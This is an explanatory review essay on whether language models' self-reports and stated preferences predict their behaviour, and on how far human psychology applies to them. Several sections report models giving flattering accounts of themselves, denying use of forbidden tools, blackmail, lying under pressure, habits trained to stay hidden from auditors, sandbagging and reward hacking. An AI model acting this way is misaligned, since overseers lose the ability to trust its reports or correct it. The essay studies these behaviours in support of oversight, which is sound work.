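A model's self-report must also tell people something they could not have worked out without asking. Suppose a chatbot says it would refuse to help plan a burglary, and it does refuse. The self-report was right, but nearly any chatbot would have given the same answer and then refused, so people learned nothing about this one in particular. Self-reports should therefore be compared with predictions based on similar models, made without asking the model itself. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outside observer who has the same evidence about that behaviour, researchers say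 it has privileged access to information about itself.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access with simple questions. They recorded a model's answer to a prompt, such as the next animal in a list. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second letter of its answer to that prompt would be. They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

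At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. A difference in general ability can't explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

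The models trained on themselves were also better calibrated. If a well-calibrated model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter of its answer 70% of the time. On animal lists, Llama's probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 points after training on itself, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for another model trained on Llama's behaviour. The training examples gave only the most likely answer, not these probabilities.

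Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. When its answer to a question had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

One suggestion is that the model works out its answer as it normally would, then reads off the letter it was asked for. Another model can't do this because it would work out a different answer. This would explain why models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. If this is right, the ability is also less useful, because anyone who can describe a prompt to a model can usually run the prompt instead.

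The advantage of self-prediction disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer, which matters more to users. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 50% of the time.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Training on facts about its own behaviour made each model much better at predicting how it would respond to altered prompts, but the other model predicted those responses just as well after training on the same facts. The models' small size may be part of the reason, since GPT-3.5, the weakest model Binder and colleagues tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself. *Agentic Large Language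 Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

### Introspection without prediction

Some researchers test whether a model can detect its own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to the activity of Claude models, and the models sometimes reported that something had been added. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ran a similar test on four freely available models, but also included prompts that suggested a concept without tampering with the models' activity. The models often reported tampering for these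 prompts too, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

This dispute has limited bearing on prediction, because a self-report can be accurate even if the model cannot observe its own activity, and a model that can detect an added concept may still be unable to predict whether it would lie to a customer. Lindsey also cites a test by Laine and colleagues that is closer to predicting a preference. Models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, and did only slightly better than chance.

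### Describing a tendency learned in training

A tendency affects many answers, so a model can't predict it by working out just one. But Betley and colleagues argued in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models can describe tendencies they learned in training, even without being trained to do so. For example, a model trained only on examples of risky choices might describe itself as a risk-taker.

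Some evidence suggests that models' descriptions of themselves can track their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models with emergent misalignment described themselves as more harmful, and that this description shifted back after further training had corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model was enough to produce accurate self-descriptions, though not in every case, and that the ability was specific to the kind of task.

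Developers could therefore ask a model the same questions before and after each round of training. If its self-description gets worse, they could investigate. Training a model not to reveal its habits can suppress this warning, as in the 2025 auditing game. However, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that made a model from that game report its hidden habits eight times as often.

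All these models had recently been trained to have a strong and fairly uniform tendency. But most users want to know about ordinary tendencies that no one deliberately trained into a model.

### Whose behaviour the answers describe

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine tests to study tendencies such as flattery, discrimination, lying under pressure and blackmail in nine models from six companies. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each test measured how often a model showed a certain behaviour in each of several situations. The flattery test, for instance, measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

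The models then predicted these rates. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that gave the same prediction for every situation scored 0. The table shows the average correlations.

| What the models saw | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
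|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the researchers gave models only a description, the models' answers about themselves were nearly useless for predicting their behaviour. Giving them the exact questions helped, but it helped about as much when the researchers asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24).

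That last comparison makes the models look worse at predicting themselves than they are, because averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their errors. Suppose ten predictors each have a correlation of 0.25 with a model's behaviour and 0.5 with one another. The correlation between their average and the behaviour is

$$\frac{0.25 \times \sqrt{10}}{\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.34$$

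although none of them is any better than the others.

Blandfort and Pawar also compared the models one at a time, which is fairer. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. The models predicted one another about as well as they predicted themselves, which suggests that their answers reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. (The 0.27 is probably higher than the 0.24 in the table because this comparison skips models that gave the same prediction throughout.)

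Some of the tests could reveal little self-knowledge because they measured behaviour that was mostly common to all the models. Models mostly find the same academic subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their accuracy was specific to one model. The share was about 97% in tests where the model acted as an airline's customer service agent and users pressed it to break the airline's rules. Models had much more to know about themselves in these tests, but the correlation between their predictions of their own rule-breaking and their behaviour was only 0.11. But this is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because each model faced just seven situations and saw only how each one began.

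Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw a description of the test and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. In a test of whether agents under pressure use forbidden tools, models that saw only a description almost always denied that they would. The researchers added the comparison with agents in general after seeing the results, so it needs to be repeated.

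The most capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not predict their own behavior from a description noticeably better than the smaller models did. The difference in correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Training changes what the model has to predict

Developers could try to improve self-reports by training a model on records of its own behaviour. But a model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict its behaviour and to produce it, so training it to predict its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift in behaviour, so they scored each model's predictions against its behaviour after training.

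Blandfort and Pawar measured the shift in four models. They trained each one to predict how often it would answer "yes" to various kinds of question. From these answers they calculated its bias towards "yes", meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The training changed this bias by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 points in Gemma 4 31B. The old records describe each model's behaviour before this change, so they are not a reliable check on the trained model's predictions.

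The trained Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). This suggests that it was describing its new behaviour, although the researchers say it partly described its old behaviour. Only Qwen2.5 72B fits their description, with correlations of 0.85 for new behaviour and 0.95 for old. The shift in behaviour is well established, but a model does not always keep predicting its old behaviour afterwards.

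The training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. In the discrimination test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 may be due to self-knowledge.

Training that made Llama better at predicting its single answers barely improved its reports of its general tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model works out its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, but that nothing in this process represents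 how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of prompts. They have not tested this explanation.

### From stated preferences to actions

A person can also ask a model what it prefers and predict its actions from that. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed leading models. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by its answers. For half of the recipients, they also asked the model for a complete ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.92, so the stated preferences were consistent across the two methods.

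In separate conversations, the models advised users and performed tasks, without instructions to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
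| Reading questions that could win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
| Longer tasks using tools such as web search, with money going to a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

The advice results are weaker evidence than they appear because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. A model that answers consistently will score well even if its preferences don't affect anything else it does. Refusals are better evidence because a model can refuse to compare two recipients without revealing which one it prefers.

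The effects on accuracy were tiny. In the model with the strongest relation, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. For the longer tasks, the researchers compared only the five most preferred recipients with the five least preferred and ran each task five times per recipient, so they could have missed a small effect. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models' persistence in such a task did depend on who would receive the donation. Slama and colleagues ran the institute's study out of concern about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but they note that they did not measure it directly.

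Blandfort and Pawar point out that studies like this one lack a baseline from other models. If all five models prefer the same recipients, one model's stated preferences might predict another model's advice almost as well as that model's own preferences do. Stated preferences would still help someone who knew nothing about chatbots predict their advice, but they would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

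Stated preferences can also fail to carry over to a different kind of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff in questionnaire-style choices than in strategic games. In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o similarly shared money generously but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the values a model endorses and the choices it makes depends partly on how researchers ask, and that many tests force a choice between two options.

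### How much to change a prediction

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can have an advantage in predicting one short answer, because it can work that answer out, but almost no advantage in predicting how often it will do something across many situations. Its stated preferences can predict its advice well when the question about its preferences is nearly the same as the one asking for advice. Training can teach a model to describe itself accurately, but mostly for the kind of behaviour the training covers.

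The correlations give a rough idea of how far a person should move her prediction after reading a self-report. If she predicts with a straight line, the right change is

$$\text{change} = r \times z \times s$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between self-reports and behaviour, $s$ is the standard deviation of the actual rates across situations, and $z$ is how many standard deviations the self-report lies above or below the model's average self-report.

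Suppose a model's rate of giving in to users has a standard deviation of 20 points across subjects, and its self-report for law is one standard deviation above its average. If the model was given only a description, not the exact questions, a forecaster should raise her prediction for law by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points. If it was given the exact questions, she should raise it by 4.8 points. If she already knows how often other models give in on law, the remaining correlation is 0.12 and the remaining standard deviation is about 17 points, so she should raise it by only about 2 points. These figures use averages over very different tests, so the right change for any one test could be larger or smaller.

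A model's stated preference should be almost enough to predict which of two recipients it would advise giving to, where the correlation was at least 0.94. It is a somewhat weaker guide to how the model would divide a sum among many recipients, where the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

Denials of harmful behaviour deserve very little weight. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would blackmail someone in a certain situation. Every model that would not do it denies that it would, and so do 95% of those that would. After a denial, the chance falls only to

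$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90} \approx 9.5\%$$

A model's admission that it would do something harmful would be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do it, 5% of the models that would do it admit it, and one in a thousand of the others wrongly says it would. An admission then raises the chance from 10% to about 85%. Nobody has measured the real rates.

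None of these studies tested whether people adjust their predictions by the right amount after reading a self-report. People who read GPT-4's explanations became much more confident but only slightly more accurate, so people may well rely too much on a fluent self-report.

Testing a model in the actual situation of interest is better than asking it what it would do. Testing it in similar, invented situations is less reliable. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, results from invented situations had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour, although the correlation reached 0.56 in the test that included blackmail, higher than for any other method there. Measurements of other models did better on average, with a correlation of 0.53. When asking is the only option, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact situation and asking what capable AI agents in general would do.

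## How far human psychology carries over to AI systems

People developed the words "belief", "preference" and "goal" to predict one another. Anyone who imagines herself in a chatbot's place, or asks it what it would do, assumes that these words also fit language models. The assumption matters because people who use these words expect certain behavior. A man who prefers tea to coffee today will probably prefer it tomorrow, and he will still prefer it if the waiter mentions coffee first.

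### Treating a machine as a rational agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that successful prediction is enough to justify describing a system as having beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then expect it to do whatever would best get it what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer can do this without knowing how the program works. She assumes the computer wants to win and can see the board, so she expects it to take an undefended queen.

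On this view, one can say that a chatbot wants something without knowing whether it is conscious. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) disagree, writing in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that language models want nothing because they are not sentient. They still measure the models' preferences with the methods economists use for people, so the disagreement makes no difference for prediction.

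Dennett's method works only if the predictor starts by attributing roughly the right desires to the system. In chess, the rules supply those desires, but nothing supplies them when a chatbot divides money. Participants in the study by He and colleagues seem to have relied instead on their own preferences and their idea of the average person's.

### A character learned from human writing

Language models may resemble people more than chess computers do, because they learn from what people have written. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic and take many of their examples from its Claude models.

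Marks, Lindsey and Olah think human psychology applies to the Assistant, the character whose side of the conversation a model writes, but not necessarily to the model itself. According to them, training on human text teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The model learns to simulate characters because predicting text often depends on understanding them. For example, if Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, continuing the story well requires some grasp of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The Assistant is distinct from the model in the same way that David is distinct from the story's author, who need not be ambitious just because David is.

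This gives a rule for predicting the effects of training: an Assistant trained to give a certain answer to a prompt should become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. For example, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. The rule also explains emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to slip security flaws into someone else's code becomes misaligned in other ways, since a person who does that is probably malicious.

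Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, and experts did not foresee emergent misalignment. A better test keeps the behaviour the same and changes what it implies about the character. If the user asks for insecure code, a character who writes it is only doing as asked, and models trained on such examples do not become broadly misaligned. An explanation based only on the code would predict the same result whether or not the user asked for it to be insecure.

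Models also describe themselves as human when no developer would have wanted them to. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah report that this direction exists even before the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in the internal activity equally well before and after that training. These results show that human concepts are available inside a model, but not how much they determine its behavior.

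Some AI mistakes look nothing like a person's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah attribute such mistakes to the model's limits as a writer, just as an author who thinks that water boils at 50°C can't write a character who knows better. This explanation may well be right, but it makes their view hard to refute, because almost any odd behaviour can count as bad writing. It also doesn't help forecasters predict which questions the model will get wrong, because they can't learn that from the Assistant's character.

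### The range of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in several essays in 2008 that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. People differ from one another, but they share a brain design and an evolutionary history. We can therefore infer little about what something wants from knowing that it is intelligent.

The essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes a mistake people make when they predict how a process will solve a problem. They look for a solution themselves and never consider those they would find repugnant. Some biologists, for example, once expected natural selection between groups to make animals restrain their breeding when food was short. When Michael Wade later bred beetles from the groups with the smallest populations, the beetles became cannibals that ate eggs and larvae. Developers can make the same mistake when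 they reward a model for answers that people approve of and expect it to become more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, such training produced more convincing wrong answers.

The argument about possible minds is weaker for language models than for an arbitrary machine, because developers train them to predict what people write. But a model can predict people without being like them, just as a novelist can write about murderers without being one. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever earns the reward, which makes it more like Wade's experiment than like learning from text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah leave open whether a model might have aims of its own beyond those of the Assistant. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a reader highlighted the question of whether more reinforcement learning will make models less like characters, and pointed to a scenario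 in which developers eventually use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for learning from text.

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues accept the comparison with characters but warn that a model may not have settled on one character. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers truthfully about it. A chatbot may claim to have thought of an object, but if someone reruns the end of the game several times, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. It had not settled on any object before naming one. A model's goals may be similarly unsettled until the conversation narrows down which character it is playing.

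*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) makes the problem look less serious by arguing that the possible characters are not equally likely and that later training mainly shapes the Assistant. However, the Assistant may be inconsistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. It warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers could be a patchwork, with values that nobody intended. Its behaviour in one situation would then be weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next than a person's behaviour would be. The Assistant can also slip out of character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah report that emotional conversations, for instance, can move a model's internal activity away from the region usual for the Assistant.

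### One pattern of behaviour, three sets of desires

Knowing exactly what a system does in every situation is not enough to work out what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this for machines that try to infer people's preferences, but the argument applies to any agent.

We can model an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ scores how much the agent wants to take each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those rewards into choices, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, which is what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

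If a simplified GPT-4o always split money equally in the giving game and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma, its choices would match those of three very different agents.

| Agent | Reward for splitting | Reward for keeping | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward |
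| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always splits and defects |

The rational agent's planner is

$$p(R)(s) = \arg\max_a R(s,a)$$

which means that in situation $s$ it takes the action $a$ with the highest reward. The anti-rational agent has the opposite desires and also chooses the opposite of what it wants, so the two reversals cancel out. The indifferent agent wants nothing and follows a fixed list. More observation can't tell them apart, because the same construction works for any number of situations.

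An observer who knows the whole policy can still predict the system perfectly until its planner changes. Suppose developers improve the system's reasoning so that it reliably takes the action with the highest reward. The rational agent will continue to split the money and defect, but the anti-rational agent will start keeping the money and cooperating, and the indifferent agent could do anything. To predict next year's model from this year's, a forecaster would need to know which of these agents she had been watching.

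Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not help identify what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so an agent with the opposite desires is about as simple as the original.

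The agents in the table are also about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour already contain the policy, and these agents need little else. A realistic account of a person would plausibly have to specify much more, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, but this is only a conjecture. The proofs assume a programming language in which reversals like those in the table are short.

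### What people assume about one another

People constantly infer one another's desires and often agree, so they must be relying on more than the behaviour they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs people add about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

Suppose a man runs along a platform as his train pulls out. Onlookers conclude that he wanted to catch the train and was too slow. His behaviour would also fit a man who wanted to miss the train and was so irrational that he ran towards it. Onlookers don't conclude this because they assume that people mostly do what serves their aims, and that when they fail, they fail in familiar ways.

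This works because the onlookers are much like the man. But the assumptions vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Models often fail in unfamiliar ways. A diner who orders the first dish on the menu every evening presumably likes it, but a model may choose the first item on a list because of its position. Someone who mistook this for a preference would wrongly expect the model to choose the same item after the list was reshuffled. Reshuffling would expose the error, but only someone who already suspected it would think to try.

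### Are a model's preferences stable enough to predict?

The best-known evidence for stable preferences is *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They tested whether giving each outcome a single number could account for the choices, which is impossible if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The numbers fitted larger models' choices better, which suggests that these models rank outcomes fairly coherently. The models that Slama and colleagues tested also ranked donation recipients consistently.

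But a model can rank options consistently within one kind of question and rank them differently in another. Cook and colleagues gave open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a version of the dictator game. In some prompts, the model advised the player who divides the money. In others, it was that player, and the prompt described the game either directly to it or as a game between Player A and Player B. The table gives the share of the money the model offered when the prompt asked for no justification, calculated from the researchers' regressions.

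| Model | As adviser | As player, addressed directly | As "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |

Mistral Small 3.2 would seem selfish to someone who had only seen it give advice, but fair to someone who had seen it play as Player A. This difference may be consistent, since a financial adviser can recommend whatever pays best and still give generously himself. It is harder to explain why the offer changes so much when the model is addressed directly instead of as Player A.

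Cook and colleagues describe the offers with a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt developed for people. If $p$ is the share the player gives away, its value to the player is

$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha\max(1-2p,\,0) - \beta\max(2p-1,\,0)$$

The player wants money but dislikes having more than the other player (with weight $\alpha$) or less (with weight $\beta$). The value of offering a share $p$ below half is $(1-\alpha) + (2\alpha - 1)p$, which rises with $p$ only if $\alpha$ is above ½. Apart from random variation, a player keeps everything if $\alpha$ is below ½ and gives half if it is above ½. The estimated $\alpha$ is about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2. All the models with an estimate except Maverick showed a stronger aversion to inequality than people typically do in similar experiments.

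The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, which suggests a real preference. But no single value of $\alpha$ can produce offers of both 6% and 51%, so a forecaster would need to know a model's role as well as its $\alpha$ to predict its offer.

The researchers then disguised the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs for the player, where a gift became a discount to the buyer. Offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. People also give less when the recipient is more distant or anonymous, so someone reasoning from human behaviour would predict the direction of the change correctly. But the models may have given less for a different reason. Their written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by steering them away from what they had read about the original game.

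Telling a model to play a particular person changed its offers surprisingly little, except in Gemma 3. Across 60 invented people, the choice of person explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6% in the other models'. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, cited her professional values to justify offering 45%, but the offer still reflected the model's usual preference for a roughly equal split.

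Preferences were least stable in a task that involved waiting. The model played a jobseeker who receives a wage offer each day and must either accept it permanently or live on unemployment benefit and wait for a better offer. The lowest wage it accepts reveals its patience, the weight $\delta$ it gives to tomorrow's income relative to today's. Estimates of $\delta$ averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, and for nearly all models their standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.3 within the same description of the task. When the researchers described the problem as a job search instead of the sale of an asset, $\delta$ rose by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and fell by 0.38 for Phi 4, so a forecaster could not have used one model's change to predict even the direction of the other's.

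Most of these models are small enough to run on modest hardware, and more capable ones may be steadier.

### When one belief predicts many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested Dennett's idea by examining whether an observer who attributes a belief to a model can predict its other answers. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. A model might have to judge whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

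For each case, the researchers inferred one number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the probability of deciding "yes" follows

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b > 0$$

so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They then inferred the belief from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, and did the same in reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

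Some decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins $r$ points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when $rz > 1 - z$, which means when

$$z > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With $r = 2$, a rational agent should bet if it thinks the chance of illness is above one third. Other prompts stated this threshold, or said that missing an ill patient was twice as bad as testing a healthy one. In all three versions, GPT-5.6 Terra switched from "no" to "yes" when it put the chance of illness close to one third. Weaker models often needed to be more confident before betting. Framing therefore matters less in stronger models, at least for decisions like these.

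In Smolin and Wilder's study, a single probability stated by the best models was over 90% as useful for prediction as all their other answers combined. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that saw only a description of the situation made nearly useless predictions of their own behaviour. The results may differ because Smolin and Wilder asked about a patient or a game rather than about the model itself.

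Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the experiment, because an agent that believed the opposite of everything and also answered in reverse would have produced the same data. Smolin and Wilder exclude such an agent by taking the stated probabilities at face value and requiring stronger beliefs to make "yes" more likely. These are sensible assumptions about rationality, and the success of the predictions shows that they are useful for capable models. But many of the prompts told the model what to aim for, so the results are much stronger evidence about beliefs than about desires.

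A belief inferred from a model's answers in one conversation may not hold in another. Researchers had two models reason about the same patient's case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. A person can also change her mind, but a model can reach different conclusions about the same case in two simultaneous conversations.

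### Goals a model chooses for itself

Experiments usually give a model its goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models choose from six goals and compared them with 175 people. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose a potion to brew and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Players earned nothing for learning the recipes and did not know that they would be tested on all of them at the end.

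People spread their choices almost evenly over the potions. The entropy of their choices, a measure of evenness, averaged 1.67, compared with $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for choosing all six equally often. They brewed the right potion in 40% of the rounds and got 64% right in the final test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the rounds but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Most models also favoured the first potion on the list, but people did not.

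Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, learned nearly all the recipes and worked through the potions in cycles, as people often did. But its 50 runs varied less than people did, and every model differed more from its closest human match than people typically differed from one another. Letting the models reason step by step improved their scores but did not make their goal choices much more humanlike.

Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as the university students in the original experiment made little difference either. This counts somewhat against the view that models play human characters. The models could presumably write a convincing story about a student who gets bored with brewing the same potion, but they did not act like such a student when told to.

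Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated brewing as a form of reward hacking, but the models may have treated success as the goal of the game. Either way, someone who predicted the models' behavior by imagining herself playing would expect them to move on after mastering a potion, out of boredom or curiosity. That prediction would be roughly right for Gemini and wrong for GPT-5. The experiment compared the models with people but did not test whether anyone would have predicted the differences.

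### Which predictions the analogy supports

Human psychology is most useful for predicting which traits go together. If training makes a model behave like a malicious person in one area, people can reasonably expect malice in others, though less if the training examples have an innocent explanation. They can also reasonably treat a capable model as having an opinion about a patient or a game, and expect its decisions in the same conversation to match that opinion, as long as the instructions make the stakes clear.

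The analogy is much worse at predicting how often a model will do something. On the persona view, a forecaster should imagine a helpful assistant, not herself. A helpful assistant would probably split money evenly, as GPT-4o did. It would probably cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma too, but GPT-4o rarely did. An assistant loyal enough to defect so that its user earns more would fit that result, but it would also keep the money instead of splitting it. GPT-4o-mini nearly always cooperated and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did, although both play much the same helpful character. "A helpful assistant" is too vague to predict any of these rates.

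Little evidence supports expecting a model to want variety, to keep the same preference when its role changes, or to ignore the order of a list. People do these things so reliably that a forecaster may not notice she is assuming a model does too. She can check each assumption by changing the role or the order and sampling the model again. Predictions about a more capable successor are harder to check, because observations of the current model fit more than one set of desires.
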